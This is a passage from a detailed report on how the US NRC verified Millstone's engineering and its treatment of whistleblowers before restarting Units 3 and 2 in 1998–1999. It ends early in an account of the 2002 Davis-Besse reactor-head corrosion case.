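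- **A large population.** The formula assumes that the sample is a tiny part of the whole, but 15 is a sizeable part of 88. Correcting for this lowers the upper limit to 14 systems, or 16 per cent. It also reduces the sample needed for the staff's original target from 59 to 39, so the staff had overstated the work required, although 39 would still have been far more than 15.
- **A random draw.** The NRC picked four systems deliberately, and the public drew the others from a list of 24. At least 60 of the 88 systems had no chance of selection.
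- **Similar, independent systems.** Eight of the 15 belonged to the diesel generator group. If the systems in a group tend to be sound or faulty together, the sample was really closer to four than to 15, and the upper limit closer to 53 per cent.

The lack of randomness did not necessarily favour the company, because the staff had looked for complicated, often-modified systems with a history of problems, where a careless review was most likely to have missed something. A good result in such systems is in one way stronger evidence than a good result in systems chosen at random, though nobody can express how much stronger as a percentage.

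Whether the sample was clean depends on what counts as a defect. Sargent & Lundy found no fault that would have stopped a safety system from working, so the 15 systems had no Level 1 or Level 2 findings. They were not clean by Taylor's stricter definition, because 14 of the 18 Level 3 findings were in the Tier 1 systems, with at least one in each of the four groups. The calculation for a clean sample does not apply under that definition.

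In the end the staff relied on engineering judgement. Callan accepted that similar faults might exist in the systems that the audit had not fully covered. He argued that they would also be of low significance, because Sargent & Lundy and the NRC had examined so much, the findings were minor and the company had corrected them thoroughly. The argument is plausible, but it has no confidence level. The NRC could test it directly by inspecting a system that Sargent & Lundy had not examined in depth.

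### What the NRC's inspectors found themselves

In August and September 1997 a team of six NRC inspectors examined the charging system, which pumps water into the reactor's cooling circuit and helps to cool the core in an emergency. The charging system was not one of the 15 systems. The inspectors found that air trapped in normally dry pipes of the recirculation spray system could reach the charging and safety injection pumps and stop them from moving water, a fault called air binding. The company had finished its search in July without identifying or evaluating the problem, and the NRC said the company should have done so.

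The company later satisfied the NRC that the trapped air would not have stopped the pumps from working. It also had six people spend eight weeks looking for similar faults in about 25 systems that would start up after a small leak of reactor coolant. They wrote 14 problem reports, 12 of which the company had to resolve before restart. The NRC staff considered this search equivalent to widening the audit and did not ask Sargent & Lundy to do more. That saved time, but the company was once again checking its own work, with the NRC inspecting the result. Inspectors also found a related failure in the boric acid transfer pumps. The company had missed the root cause, and its correction had not prevented air binding.

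Other NRC teams later inspected areas that Sargent & Lundy had reviewed. One inspected parts of the systems that the firm had audited in depth and found three violations, all of low safety significance. It judged the audit generally thorough but asked the firm to look further in several areas, including how a single failure could disable duplicate electrical controls. Another team examined accident systems and change processes. It found errors in the calculations of the radiation dose that people would receive after an accident, and a section of the plant's operating rules that the company's review had not covered. Sargent & Lundy extended its review at each team's request, but neither extension produced new findings.

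By May 1998 NRC inspectors had found 28 violations that the agency considered equivalent to Level 3 findings, compared with Sargent & Lundy's 18 Level 3 findings. The inspectors found roughly one for every 400 hours of work, and the firm found one for every 9,000. The comparison is unfair to Sargent & Lundy because the inspectors could choose where to look, while the firm had to work through sound calculations as well as faulty ones. Many of the NRC's violations also concerned procedures. Even so, a small team still found many problems after 160,000 hours of auditing. None of the faults on either list would have disabled a safety system.

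The inspectors also looked for signs that Sargent & Lundy was going easy on its client. They found that its reviewers did not hesitate to write reports, and they saw no evidence that its managers had tried to minimize or block them. Early on, the NRC's staff asked the firm to reconsider the levels it had assigned to a number of findings, and made it reissue some minor errors it had dismissed as invalid. Later, inspectors reviewed about 70 Level 4 findings in which the plant did not match its drawings, and they agreed with the firm's grading. The evidence does not suggest favouritism, but the early corrections show why the NRC needed to read the reports itself.

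A test exposed the clearest failure of foresight. The company's review had found that the pumps of the recirculation spray system might not have enough pressure at their inlets after an accident. To reduce the flow, engineers fitted a plate with a narrow opening just upstream of an expansion bellows, a flexible joint in the pipe, though they knew this arrangement was unusual. The reactor's supplier, Westinghouse, calculated that at 2,200 gallons a minute the arrangement would cause only the beginnings of cavitation, in which bubbles form and collapse in fast-moving water. The company tested the pumps at about 2,700 gallons a minute. The metal liners inside the bellows came loose, and water swept broken pieces down the pipe. The company recovered all of them except possibly nine small fragments, which it and the NRC concluded would do no harm.

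The company itself discovered the damage. The manufacturer's limits covered vibration only along the pipe, but the test engineers had noticed sideways vibration on the first three pumps and told their colleagues. The company obtained fuller limits, and the fourth pump failed them. Workers found the broken liners when they took the pipe apart to move the plate. The company's internal oversight group had also warned that the bellows might fail, and had blocked the next stage of startup until it was satisfied. Managers at Millstone had once left George Galatis's memo about the fuel pool unanswered for three months. This time engineers raised a doubt and the company acted on it, which is modest evidence that the organization had changed.

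The NRC asked why Sargent & Lundy had not foreseen the failure. The firm replied that it had relied on Westinghouse's analysis and knew that Millstone's owner would test the design. By relying on that analysis, the firm had also accepted its assumptions, and the test conditions differed from those Westinghouse had analysed. The staff concluded that the company's design controls had worked reasonably well, because nobody had declared the system ready for use before the tests were complete. A year later Travers, who succeeded Callan as executive director, was more critical. He told the commissioners that the company had not thoroughly engineered several late modifications at Unit 3, and that one of them had damaged equipment.

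### The second audit, at Unit 2

Millstone needed only one more audit, because the company decided in 1998 to close Unit 1 permanently. The contractor for Unit 2 was Parsons Power Group, which the company selected and the NRC approved under the same rules. Members of the public again objected to who was paying. Progress was slower than at Unit 3. According to *Status Report on the Continuing Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station* (Travers, 1998), the company and the NRC had devoted few resources to Unit 2's restart until late 1998 because Unit 3 came first.

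| | Unit 3 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor | Sargent & Lundy | Parsons Power Group |
| Period | May 1997 to June 1998 | July 1997 to March 1999 |
| Contractor's effort | About 160,000 hours | About 223,500 technical hours |
| Systems the company reviewed | 88 | 63 |
| Systems audited in depth | 15 | 11 |
| Accident systems checked in Tier 2 | 22 | 56 |
| Change processes and past changes | 11 processes, about 300 changes | 14 processes, about 460 changes |
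| NRC inspection hours | About 12,000 | About 9,500 |
| Level 1 and 2 findings | 0 | 0 |
| Level 3 findings | 22 | 75 |
| Level 4 findings | 580 (May 1998) | 521 |
| NRC findings equivalent to Level 3 | 28 (May 1998) | 29 |

At Unit 2, Parsons examined fewer systems in depth but checked the accident functions of nearly all of them. It looked at how people there had used the written change procedures but did not reassess the procedures themselves, which applied to the whole site and had passed at Unit 3. NRC inspectors also took over part of the follow-up, reviewing the corrections for 45 of the 75 Level 3 findings while Parsons reviewed the other 30.

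The staff gave two main reasons for the higher number of Level 3 findings. First, Unit 2 was older, and its design and licensing bases left more room for interpretation. Where they were unclear, Parsons generally chose the stricter reading and the company agreed. Second, the company had declared its search complete too early. It knew of problems in areas such as fire protection and the separation of electrical cables, but it was still looking for individual cases when the audit began. About 20 of the Level 3 findings were cases that Parsons found before the company did.

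Without those 20, Unit 2 would still have had about 55, two and a half times as many as Unit 3. Age and unclear documents may account for much of the remaining gap, but the staff did not measure how much. The premature declaration is harder to excuse, because the audit depended on the company finishing its own search properly. Parsons also found that the company had no reliable way to keep the assumptions in its accident analyses consistent with the plant and its procedures. In response, the company widened its review and tightened its design rules.

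At Unit 2, Parsons initially classed many of the Level 4 findings as Level 3, and lowered them after the company supplied more information. A paid auditor anxious to please its client could do the same, but the NRC was closely involved in reviewing these findings and found no reason to widen the audit. In two cases Parsons was stricter than the NRC. It rejected the company's reading of its licence and referred the dispute to the NRC, which sided with the company both times.

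Parsons' audit still missed an error in a system it had covered in depth, the auxiliary feedwater system, which supplies water to the steam generators when the normal supply fails. NRC inspectors examined this system in August and September 1998 and found that a note in one of the plant's manuals would have let operators close off the only auxiliary supply to one of the two steam generators. If a steam pipe had then broken at the other generator, the intact one would have received no auxiliary feedwater. The company's review had also missed the error. The inspectors confirmed that operators had never run the plant that way, so they rated the error's actual significance as low.

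The NRC asked both Parsons and the company to look for similar errors. Parsons found none in the parts of the manual that covered the systems it had audited. The company also checked the manual and found one, concerning the handling of new fuel.

In April 1999 Travers recommended that the commissioners close the August 1996 order. He reported that the company now had programs that would keep Unit 2 within its design and licensing bases, "if properly implemented".

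## The outside check on how Millstone treated its employees, 1997–1999

Under the NRC's order of October 1996, Little Harbor Consultants oversaw how Northeast Nuclear Energy Company treated employees who raised safety concerns. Little Harbor had no written specification for trust between workers and managers, whereas the engineers at Sargent & Lundy could compare a pump with its design documents. John Markowicz, vice-chairman of Connecticut's Nuclear Energy Advisory Council, told the commissioners at a public meeting on 1 May 1998 that a colleague had likened the task to trying to grasp smoke (NRC, *Briefing on Selected Issues Related to Proposed Restart of Millstone Unit 3*, 1998).

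Little Harbor's team leader had chaired a review group at Comanche Peak, a Texas plant that had also needed outside verification. Another member had coordinated the employee concerns program at the South Texas Project, and a third was a lawyer who specialized in wrongful dismissal and discrimination. Callan reported that NRC staff had read the members' résumés, interviewed each by telephone, and asked the firm and the company to certify under oath that the team was financially independent. The staff gave formal approval on 19 August 1997, after Little Harbor had finished its first round of interviews.

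### Twelve attributes and five grades

Little Harbor's oversight plan listed 12 attributes of an "ideal" safety culture and assigned them to the four criteria the company had set for restart. Little Harbor graded each attribute and criterion on a five-step scale from red (significant weakness) through yellow minus, yellow and yellow plus to green (world class). Red or yellow minus meant the site was not ready to restart.

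| The company's criterion | Little Harbor's view on 7 April 1998 |
|---|---|
| Employees are willing to raise concerns | Yellow plus and improving |
| Managers evaluate, prioritize and resolve issues effectively | Acceptable, and unchanged since the first rating |
| The employee concerns program resolves what other channels do not | Yellow and improving |
| Managers find and correct places where the work environment is failing, including cases of retaliation | Acceptable, after a red as late as February |

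The team set these grades by discussion, not by a formula. John Griffin, its deputy leader, told the commissioners that members considered together everything that had happened since the last rating, including interview results, their own observations and the company's performance indicators, and debated until they agreed. A different team could have given different grades on the same evidence. Rosemary Bassilakis of the Citizens Awareness Network, a local group, complained that the scale had changed. She said that a grade described as still requiring management action had at first been good enough for a restart, and that Little Harbor rearranged the scale after people questioned the wording.

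Much of Little Harbor's evidence came from structured interviews. The firm interviewed 239 people in June and July 1997 and 298 in February 1998, choosing them to cover every work group. Most of the people interviewed in February had not taken part before. Little Harbor contacted people and scheduled the interviews itself, and it promised not to attribute comments to anyone. Workers answered some questions with a yes or no, some with a score from 1 to 5, and others in their own words. Of the 298 people, 24 had volunteered, and Little Harbor found that leaving them out made essentially no difference to the results.

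Everyone in both rounds said they would report a problem that could affect the plant's safety. If the 298 people had been a random sample, that result would give 95 per cent confidence that at most about 1 per cent of the workforce would answer differently, which is equivalent to 26 of the roughly 2,600 people who filled in the company's own survey.

But the question could not detect the problem that had led to the order. In the summer of 1997, Little Harbor found that workers would raise safety concerns but were generally worried about what would happen to them if they did. Workers gave the same unanimous answer then and the following February, when the firm considered them much less worried. The NRC's review group had warned in 1996 that Millstone employees did not give meaningful answers to direct questions about trust.

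The scored questions were more useful. Workers rated their confidence that the company would address and resolve safety concerns at an average of 4.3 in summer 1997 and 4.5 in February 1998. Those interviewed in summer 1997 also rated their confidence a year earlier, at 3.3. Most of the improvement therefore came before the first interviews, and the evidence for it is what workers remembered. Scores for communication, teamwork and managers' attitude toward people who raised concerns also rose between the two rounds.

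One result worsened in February, when more people said that pressure to restart was affecting workers' willingness to raise safety issues. Little Harbor went back to some of them to ask why and concluded that they were repeating talk among colleagues. It found no case in which a manager had told anyone that raising a concern would delay the restart.

### Files, recommendations and the NRC's own check

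Little Harbor also reviewed the records of every case that the employee concerns program had closed between December 1996 and July 1997. It found that investigators had not followed their own manual, that they had not resolved or closed concerns consistently, and that some employees had lost confidence in the program. The company then made major changes. In spring 1998 Little Harbor reviewed every file that involved alleged retaliation, along with a large share of the others, and found the casework substantially better. These case reviews are stronger evidence than the interviews, because a badly investigated case leaves a record that a reviewer can check.

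Little Harbor made about 111 recommendations at seven public meetings between May 1997 and March 1998. By 1 April 1998 the company had responded to all but four. Little Harbor fully accepted 43 of the responses, accepted another 24 while it monitored the results, and still had to evaluate the remaining 40 further. It endorsed the restart six days later, when about two-fifths of its recommendations were still unsettled.

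NRC staff reviewed Little Harbor's work on site in December 1997 and January 1998. The NRC's letter to the firm's president, John Beck, *Little Harbor Consultants, Inc. Oversight of NNECO Programs for Handling Employee Concerns* (1998), called the oversight effective but named two weaknesses. Little Harbor's first quarterly report had too little detail, and the firm had not been formally tracking the company's responses to its recommendations. Little Harbor had corrected both by April. Callan added that the NRC team had found several company programs that Little Harbor had not yet examined, and that Little Harbor then examined them.

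The NRC did less of its own checking here than in the engineering audit. Its evaluators read 18 files from the concerns program and found that the evidence supported the company's conclusions in all of them, although the company had closed one case too early. They also sat in on training sessions and interviewed managers. Callan acknowledged that the staff relied "considerably" on Little Harbor's findings. NRC inspectors had found equipment faults at Unit 3 that neither the company nor Sargent & Lundy had reported, but nobody ran a comparable search for frightened workers whom Little Harbor might have missed.

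### What the company built

Bruce Kenyon, who took over Millstone's management in September 1996, told the commissioners that workers had largely lost trust in management by the time he arrived. By May 1998 he had replaced all but one of the officers, and about 85 per cent of the directors were new to their jobs. He also hired Paul Blanche, a former whistleblower, as a consultant.

A volunteer task force designed the new concerns program. Many of its members had had bad experiences when they raised concerns. Its January 1997 report led to a plan with more than 130 action items. Little Harbor thought the approach adequate, but told the company that the plan did not cover the full scope of the NRC's order and gave no clear way to measure success.

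The concerns program had three or four full-time staff before the order and about 25 by April 1998, about 15 of them contractors. An interviewer recorded each concern and tried to settle it informally. If that failed, the staff classified the concern by its importance to safety and assigned an investigator, who was supposed to keep the employee informed.

An Employee Concerns Oversight Panel of Millstone workers oversaw the program and reported directly to Kenyon. It surveyed about 300 people each quarter and quickly asked for people's views after any incident that might have frightened them. The restart also needed the panel's approval. The panel started work in mid-1997 but accomplished little until October, when it had enough full-time members.

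The company also surveyed workers, who rated their supervisors from 1 (ineffective) to 8 (extraordinary). The average rose from 4.71 in November 1996 to 5.70 in June 1997 and 5.80 that November. Managers who scored below 4 had to improve, and Kenyon said the company had removed many of those in the bottom tenth. Bassilakis objected that the 1996 and 1997 surveys were not comparable and that Little Harbor should not have let the company present them to the commissioners as a trend.

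Finally, an Executive Review Board examined every proposed reprimand, suspension, demotion, removal from duties or dismissal before managers could carry it out. Its four members were the vice-president of operations, the director of human resources, the manager of contracts and the manager responsible for the work environment. They asked whether the action might be retaliation and whether it might frighten other workers even if it was justified. The company set up the board because two disciplinary cases had gone badly in the summer of 1997.

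### Retaliation under the new managers

In July 1997 the company disciplined current and former members of its training department. As an example of high standards, Kenyon later told the commissioners that the company had disciplined a significant number of people for lack of diligence over the training requirements for licensed operators, apparently in this same episode. Workers alleged discrimination, and others became wary of speaking up.

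That July and August managers also acted against two contractors who worked on motor-operated valves. The company investigated, concluded that managers had dismissed the two men in retaliation, and reinstated them. According to Deborah Katz, president of the Citizens Awareness Network, the company demoted the managers responsible but did not fire them. Little Harbor investigated both the training and valve cases itself and issued formal reports, which Callan said helped the company see the weaknesses in its procedures.

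A third dispute began that winter, while the NRC's evaluators were on site, when the company moved a maintenance manager to another department and people who worked for him questioned the decision. Kenyon told the commissioners in May that the company had reinstated a manager after realizing it had handled his removal badly. He was probably referring to this case.

NRC staff took the three incidents as signs that managers were now willing to admit mistakes and correct them quickly. That view has some support, since the old management had ignored critical reports for years. But the valve case happened about six months after the company began carrying out its plan, when Little Harbor was already at the site and Kenyon's new managers were in charge. The new system detected and reversed retaliation but did not prevent it. The prospect of being reinstated after a dismissal might do little to reassure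 a worker deciding whether to speak up.

The number of cases the company substantiated depended heavily on whether it was looking for illegal retaliation or a chilling effect. David Amerine, the vice-president responsible for the work environment, had his staff reclassify 228 completed cases going back to December 1996. In 56 of them, an employee had alleged something that might amount to illegal retaliation under the NRC's employee protection rule, 10 CFR 50.7. The company substantiated three of these, all from the valve case, and rejected 36. It could not decide eight and needed more information on nine. When the staff checked the same 56 cases for a chilling effect, they substantiated 16.

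Little Harbor still rated the company red on dealing with retaliation in February 1998, but found it acceptable on 7 April. Billie Garde, who presented this part of the evaluation to the commissioners, said that new checks and balances, a stronger concerns program, the interviews and an extraordinary commitment from senior executives had strongly influenced that decision. Most of these were safeguards around the line managers. Jackson, the NRC's chairman, asked whether they were compensating for managers whose judgement was still poor. Garde replied that the managers' judgement had measurably improved. She said their instincts were often right, but they hesitated to follow them because they had grown up in a culture that did not reward doing so.

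### Numbers open to two readings

By the spring of 1998, the company and the NRC were tracking many figures on the work environment, but most of them, such as the number of employee concerns, could plausibly be interpreted in more than one way.

| | 1996 | 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Allegations the NRC received about Millstone | 71 | 74 |
| Substantiated by April 1998 | 14 | 10 |
| Still open in April 1998 | 21 | 24 |
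| Concerns the company received | 96 | 199 |
| Substantiated by April 1998 | 53 | 109 |

The NRC received 74 allegations from Millstone in 1997, more than from any other nuclear plant site. In 1996 the NRC's review group had taken an average of 42 a year as a sign that the company's own channels for raising concerns did not work. Callan argued that the 1997 count did not by itself show a poor work environment, because management was urging people to speak up and other recovering plants had also continued to produce many allegations. He pointed out that employees were now taking far more concerns to the company than to the NRC.

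The comparison partly supports him. The company received 57 per cent of the combined total in 1996 and 73 per cent in 1997. It substantiated about 55 per cent of its cases in both years, so the doubling did not come from more trivial complaints, at least by the company's own judgement. The increase could still partly reflect more trouble on the site as well as more willingness to report it. If employees had been switching from the NRC to the company, the NRC's count should also have fallen in 1997. It did not fall until early 1998, and then only slightly, from an average of about six a month to five in both January and February.

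Little Harbor's best-known figure was that 88 per cent of the concerns program users it contacted said they would use the program again, up from 50 per cent the previous summer. The two figures come from different groups of users. The later group had mostly dealt with the reorganized program, so its answers are a fair test of the changes. They do not show whether people who had a bad experience in early 1997 had regained their confidence, or why other workers had never used the program.

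Amerine also told the commissioners that the share of concerns arriving anonymously or with a request for confidentiality had fallen from 40 per cent in 1997 to 36 per cent so far in 1998. Requests for confidentiality were falling, while anonymous reports were rising. He took this as a sign that fear had subsided, because people who wanted an answer were now willing to give their names. He thought those who reported anonymously cared less about getting a reply. Jackson asked whether anonymity might have more to do with fear of retaliation, and told him that statistics could be read many ways.

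The weakest figure was the number of "focus areas", the company's name for groups in which people could not or would not raise and resolve problems. There were 33 in mid-1997 and nine in March 1998. But the NRC's evaluators noticed that the company had added no new ones, even though it was intervening in various groups to deal with trouble. The company explained that it no longer counted a group as a focus area if it caught the problem early. The NRC staff accepted the policy but warned that the number might no longer be a useful indicator. A week after Callan sent that warning to the commissioners, Amerine showed them the count, now down to eight, as a measure of progress, and said that some new cases had by then met the criteria.

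### "Isolate cynics"

In early 1998 a company document on management strategies, known as the Focus 98 memo, became public. It included the phrase "isolate cynics" and, according to Katz, also mentioned "pockets of negativity". The company was then trying to convince the NRC that it welcomed dissent, but "isolate cynics" suggested that some of its managers still wanted to keep critics away from everyone else.

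Kenyon told the commissioners that the company had promptly repudiated the phrase and commissioned an independent investigation into where it came from. Katz asked why two executives had resigned if the phrase had been a harmless accident. Her group and the Nuclear Information and Resource Service, a national organization critical of nuclear power, had petitioned the NRC over the document and wanted a ruling before any restart. David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists, who otherwise accepted Little Harbor's conclusions about the work environment, agreed with them on this.

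The document is evidence of a few people's attitudes and cannot by itself show how the other managers behaved. But it came from inside the company and was not written for the NRC, so it is useful in a way that a survey answer or a presentation is not. The commissioners asked their staff for an updated assessment before the next meeting, on 2 June.

### The arguments of 1 May 1998

The staff had recommended finding the company's work environment adequate for the restart of Unit 3, and Little Harbor agreed. Both wanted outside oversight to continue. Beck told the commissioners that progress had depended partly on extraordinary measures by management, and that good behaviour at the company had to become self-sustaining. He said his team still needed to see how the organization behaved with a reactor running, and that he would know it was time to leave when Little Harbor no longer made a difference.

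Katz drew the opposite conclusion from the same evidence, arguing that if the company still needed Little Harbor, it was not ready to restart. The company had received its first passing grade on retaliation less than four weeks earlier, and she wanted at least six months of passing grades before a restart, as a school would expect of a student. Bassilakis added that the grades left no margin, so a single incident after restart could return the company to a failing grade, and by then it would be much harder to shut the reactor down. She also thought that former utility executives at Little Harbor were biased toward management and had worked too closely with it.

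The request for a longer trial was reasonable, since a few weeks of acceptable performance are weak evidence of lasting habits. But a trial with the reactor shut down could not show how managers would behave when production mattered again, which was Beck's question. The NRC could have required the six months first and continued the oversight afterwards, though this would have kept the reactor idle for longer.

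Susan Perry-Luxton of the Citizens Regulatory Commission, a residents' group in Millstone's home town of Waterford, said that several workers a week were still calling her because they did not trust the concerns program. One had told her the previous week that workers thought Little Harbor was too close to the utility. Nobody could verify how many workers felt this way, but they were the ones Little Harbor's interviews were most likely to miss.

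She gave the rest of her time to Guy Mendenhall, a retired navy captain who had commanded two nuclear submarines. He had worked in Millstone's oversight and self-assessment groups for five years and resigned that February. He said twenty years of bad management had created habits that nobody could remove in two years. He thought employees had learned what to say in interviews but not how to work differently in the plant.

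One case supported part of Mendenhall's argument. On his last day, he filed a report about a loophole in the handling of faulty measuring and test equipment. Since he would not be there to answer questions, he named his supervisor as the person to consult. The company's rules required it to explain its decision to whoever had raised the problem, but it closed the report without speaking to the supervisor. Mendenhall found out a month later and brought it up at a public meeting in April. The company then agreed that there was a problem.

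His report did not describe an immediate danger. When Commissioner Nils Diaz asked whether he had ever seen public health and safety compromised, Mendenhall said that people had reported and dealt with anything of that kind he had seen. The episode still resembled the company's old failure to act on what its employees told it, and it happened while the company was preparing its case for restart.

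Lochbaum worried more about the program for fixing technical problems than about the work environment. He had reviewed the company's replies to several dozen of Sargent & Lundy's findings and estimated that the auditors had sent about 20 per cent back for more work. If the company could not get its most closely watched corrections right, he argued, it would probably do worse once the outsiders had gone. He wanted inspectors or other experienced observers at the reactor around the clock, but he did not ask the NRC to keep it shut on these grounds.

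Other speakers supported the restart. Thomas Sheridan, who headed Waterford's town government, said employees he knew had noticed a marked improvement. Markowicz thought Little Harbor had done a credible job, but wanted it to stay until the number of concerns and allegations fell to the industry average or the level of the best-run plants.

The most striking support came from four workers whom the company had laid off in January 1996 and later rehired. Harry Blank, speaking for them, said that each had raised safety concerns and that the old managers had labelled them whistleblowers or poor team players. When employees complained about their treatment, he said, the former leaders told them to get a dog if they wanted loyalty. The company had since welcomed the four back and given one of them a job in the concerns program. They had more reason than most to distrust the company, but they also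 had their jobs back, so they had a stake in what they said, and they could speak only for people who had chosen to return.

### The vote on Unit 3

On 19 May, the commissioners accepted the staff's view of the work environment, with conditions. According to the NRC's *Commission Concurs with Staff on Three Millstone Restart Issues* (1998), a press release issued two days later, Little Harbor would stay until the Commission decided it was no longer needed. The staff would also carry out a special team inspection before the end of Unit 3's next refuelling outage to check whether the company was working through its backlog of repairs and whether its internal oversight was still effective.

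The second meeting, on 2 June, lasted eight hours and covered the remaining issues, including the engineering audit. On 15 June the Commission authorized the restart, a decision Hoyle recorded in a memo to Callan, *Staff Requirements* (1998). The Commission also moved Unit 3 from Category 3 to Category 2 on the watch list and left Callan to confirm that the company had completed the last items before he allowed the reactor to start.

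The commissioners knew they were deciding before anyone could be certain the changes would last. They called the company's corrective action program adequate for restart but said that long-term performance was the best test of whether it would stay effective. They supported a staff plan for another team inspection within a year. They also wanted Little Harbor's oversight to end "as soon as feasible", while some residents wanted it to continue until the company had proved itself. Hoyle's memo did not mention the "isolate cynics" document.

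The NRC's *Commission Authorizes Restart of Millstone Unit 3 When Permitted by NRC Staff* (1998), a press release of the same day, listed technical matters that were still open, including tests and a licence amendment. The company would raise the reactor's power in stages and pause at agreed "hold points" for evaluation. Inspectors would watch from the control room around the clock during key parts of the process, much as Lochbaum had asked.

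Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, reported that the company also had to show improvement in how it aligned valves and how operators performed as the plant heated up. Kenyon had told the commissioners in May that about five events during the first heat-up had disappointed him. After two years without running the reactor, the operators thought they knew how to do the work but were rusty. The company had responded with more thorough briefings and extra staff in the control room.

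Callan approved the restart on 29 June, after his staff had verified the last technical and program issues, according to the NRC's *NRC Staff Authorizes Northeast Utilities to Begin Restart of Millstone Unit 3* (1998). The reactor started in July, after being shut down for more than two years.

### Ending the oversight

Little Harbor stayed on in a smaller role. NRC staff visited Millstone about every three weeks and did week-long evaluations in August and October 1998. Travers (1999), in *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight*, then asked the commissioners to end the October 1996 order. He reported that the company had kept up its performance for seven months with little involvement from Little Harbor. Employee surveys were still positive, and a team from GPU Nuclear, another reactor operator, had given the concerns program a very good review. Allegations to the NRC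 had dropped substantially over the previous four or five months, whereas the figures a year earlier had shown no such drop.

But the organization Travers described was still changing. The company was restructuring the management of the whole site and had a new vice-president in charge of the work environment. The employee panel had taken on too much, and the company was still rebuilding it under a new charter. Human resources staff were to take over some of the concerns program's investigations, but the plan had hardly progressed, so the NRC's evaluators could not judge it. Travers wrote that "some fragility" remained and recommended further inspections and independent audits.

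The NRC had also not yet decided what enforcement action to take in the valve contractors' case from summer 1997, and Travers did not expect it to announce a decision until after the commissioners had considered his recommendation. The commissioners would therefore judge whether the company had corrected its treatment of employees before their own agency had resolved the clearest recent example of retaliation.

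The company also proposed to drop a restriction in its contract with Little Harbor and use the firm for periodic assessments. The restriction barred Little Harbor from working at any Northeast Utilities plant for 12 months after the order closed, so that it would have no reason to write flattering reports in the hope of being hired again. Travers had no objection. He wrote that the firm had been independent and critical throughout, and that several local people wanted it to stay.

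Those were good reasons to value Little Harbor, and replacing it would have meant losing people who knew the site and had earned some local trust. But the restriction existed so that the public would not have to rely on anyone's opinion of Little Harbor's character. Little Harbor told the NRC on 24 November that it would support ending its oversight role, and on 9 December the company wrote that it intended to keep using the firm afterwards. Nothing in Travers's account suggests that the prospect of more work influenced Little Harbor's advice. Even so, a waiver would show the next verifier that a satisfied client could get such a restriction lifted.

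The commissioners discussed the recommendation at a public meeting on 19 January 1999. A month later they had still not voted, according to *Staff Requirements* (Vietti-Cook, 1999), a memo from the Commission's secretary. They had asked the staff how closely the NRC would inspect Millstone's work environment compared with an average plant's, and what would trigger closer attention. They also wanted the agency to process allegations of retaliation faster without losing accuracy.

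The Commission lifted the order. An NRC staff speaker told Connecticut's advisory council in February 2000 that it had done so "last January", but the secretary's memo shows that the Commission had not yet voted as of 19 February 1999. The speaker added that the Commission had attached a provision that Little Harbor, whose contract had barred it from staying, would continue to oversee the company.

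## Davis-Besse under an NRC oversight panel, 2002–2004

Three years after the outside audits at Millstone ended, the NRC again had to judge whether a company was fit to run a reactor, this time at Davis-Besse. It relied mainly on its own inspectors, directed by a panel of NRC managers. It first ordered outside assessments on the day it approved the restart.

### The hole in the vessel head

In early March 2002, during a refuelling shutdown, workers at Davis-Besse found a pineapple-sized cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel, the steel container that holds the fuel and its cooling water. The lid, called the head, was 18 feet across and weighed 80 tons. Corrosion had eaten through 165 millimetres of carbon steel and left only the stainless steel lining, 6.35 millimetres thick, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The lining was not designed to hold the reactor's pressure. GAO reported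 in May 2004 that it had bulged slightly and showed signs of cracking.

The damage began in the tubes that pass through the head and carry the control rod drive mechanisms. The cooling water contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. According to an NRC fact sheet, high temperatures and pressures can crack the tubes, and water then seeps out and evaporates. The boric acid left behind corrodes the steel under the right conditions. This had probably gone on at Davis-Besse for several years.

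If the lining had burst, cooling water would have poured out of the vessel, and the core would probably have melted unless the emergency systems worked. That April an NRC official told Ideastream Public Media (2002) that those systems could have kept the reactor cool, though he called it a significant challenge. David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists replied that, according to an NRC report from the previous year, such systems would not work at 82 per cent of US plants.

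Findings during the shutdown gave his doubts some support. After a large leak, emergency pumps would have to draw water from a sump in the containment building, and loose debris such as paint chips could block the sump. According to the NRC's *Davis-Besse IMC 0350 Panel Process Plan* (2004), the agency issued a Yellow finding, the second most serious of four grades, because the company had not corrected problems with the coatings inside containment. The company also found that debris could damage its high-pressure injection pumps. The NRC's early assurance was firmer than the condition of the equipment justified, although these faults do not prove that cooling would have failed.

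The NRC gave its most serious grade, Red, to the failures that had let the reactor vessel head corrode. It estimated that these failures had raised the chance of core damage by more than one in 10,000 per year of operation.

### Production first

The corrosion had left signs since at least 1996. That year an engineer who inspected the head reported that he could not tell the condition of the metal under the remaining boric acid, or whether the acid came from leaking flanges or from the tubes. The company planned a full root cause analysis. In November 1998, seven months after staff documented new deposits, the plant engineering manager downgraded it to a lighter review, which he wrote would "more than support efforts to prevent recurrence". These details come from the company's August 2002 investigation, which critics of the restart later attached to a letter to the NRC.

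The company restarted the plant after three consecutive refuelling outages without removing all the boric acid from the reactor head. Its engineers relied on an analysis that the head was too hot to corrode much. Boric acid was also clogging the filters of radiation monitors and settling on the air coolers in the containment building. Nuclear Engineering International reported that workers had to clean the coolers nine times in 1999, after several years when no cleaning was needed. FirstEnergy acknowledged that its staff had noticed each of these problems but had not recognized what they meant together.

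The August 2002 investigation traced this to a "production focus established by management", combined with doing the minimum the regulations required. People had come to accept degraded equipment. According to the NRC's *Approval to Restart the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* (2004), the company also blamed a weak corrective action program, poor analysis of what the acid meant for safety, and failure to follow its own rules requiring workers to clean off the acid and look for corrosion. At Millstone, too, employees had for years recorded problems that managers left uncorrected.

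Myers (2003), the company's chief operating officer, pointed out in *Transmittal of Revision 6 of the Davis-Besse Return to Service Plan* that before the discovery all the NRC's ratings of the plant had been green and the industry's own evaluators had found no significant weaknesses. GAO found that the NRC inspected the plant less because it considered the company a good performer. During the 2000 refuelling outage, the NRC's resident inspector saw a picture of rust and boric acid on the reactor head, but NRC inspectors did not understand how serious such signs were.

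### The NRC's decision to let the plant keep running

In August 2001, after cracked tubes were found at the Oconee plant, the NRC asked the owners of similar reactors to inspect theirs by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. Inspection required a shutdown, and FirstEnergy wanted to wait until its planned refuelling at the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse, then dropped it and agreed with the company on a shutdown date of 16 February.

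GAO could not tell whether this decision had been reasonable, because the NRC had documented so little of it and gave no rationale for more than a year. The agency had no guidance on when to shut a plant, so it used its guidance on licence amendments instead. Its staff first concluded that the plant did not meet several of the safety factors in that guidance, and the NRC did not record whether or how the plant later met them. The NRC's risk estimate was above the level it normally accepted, and GAO's consultants thought the estimate was too uncertain to have much value.

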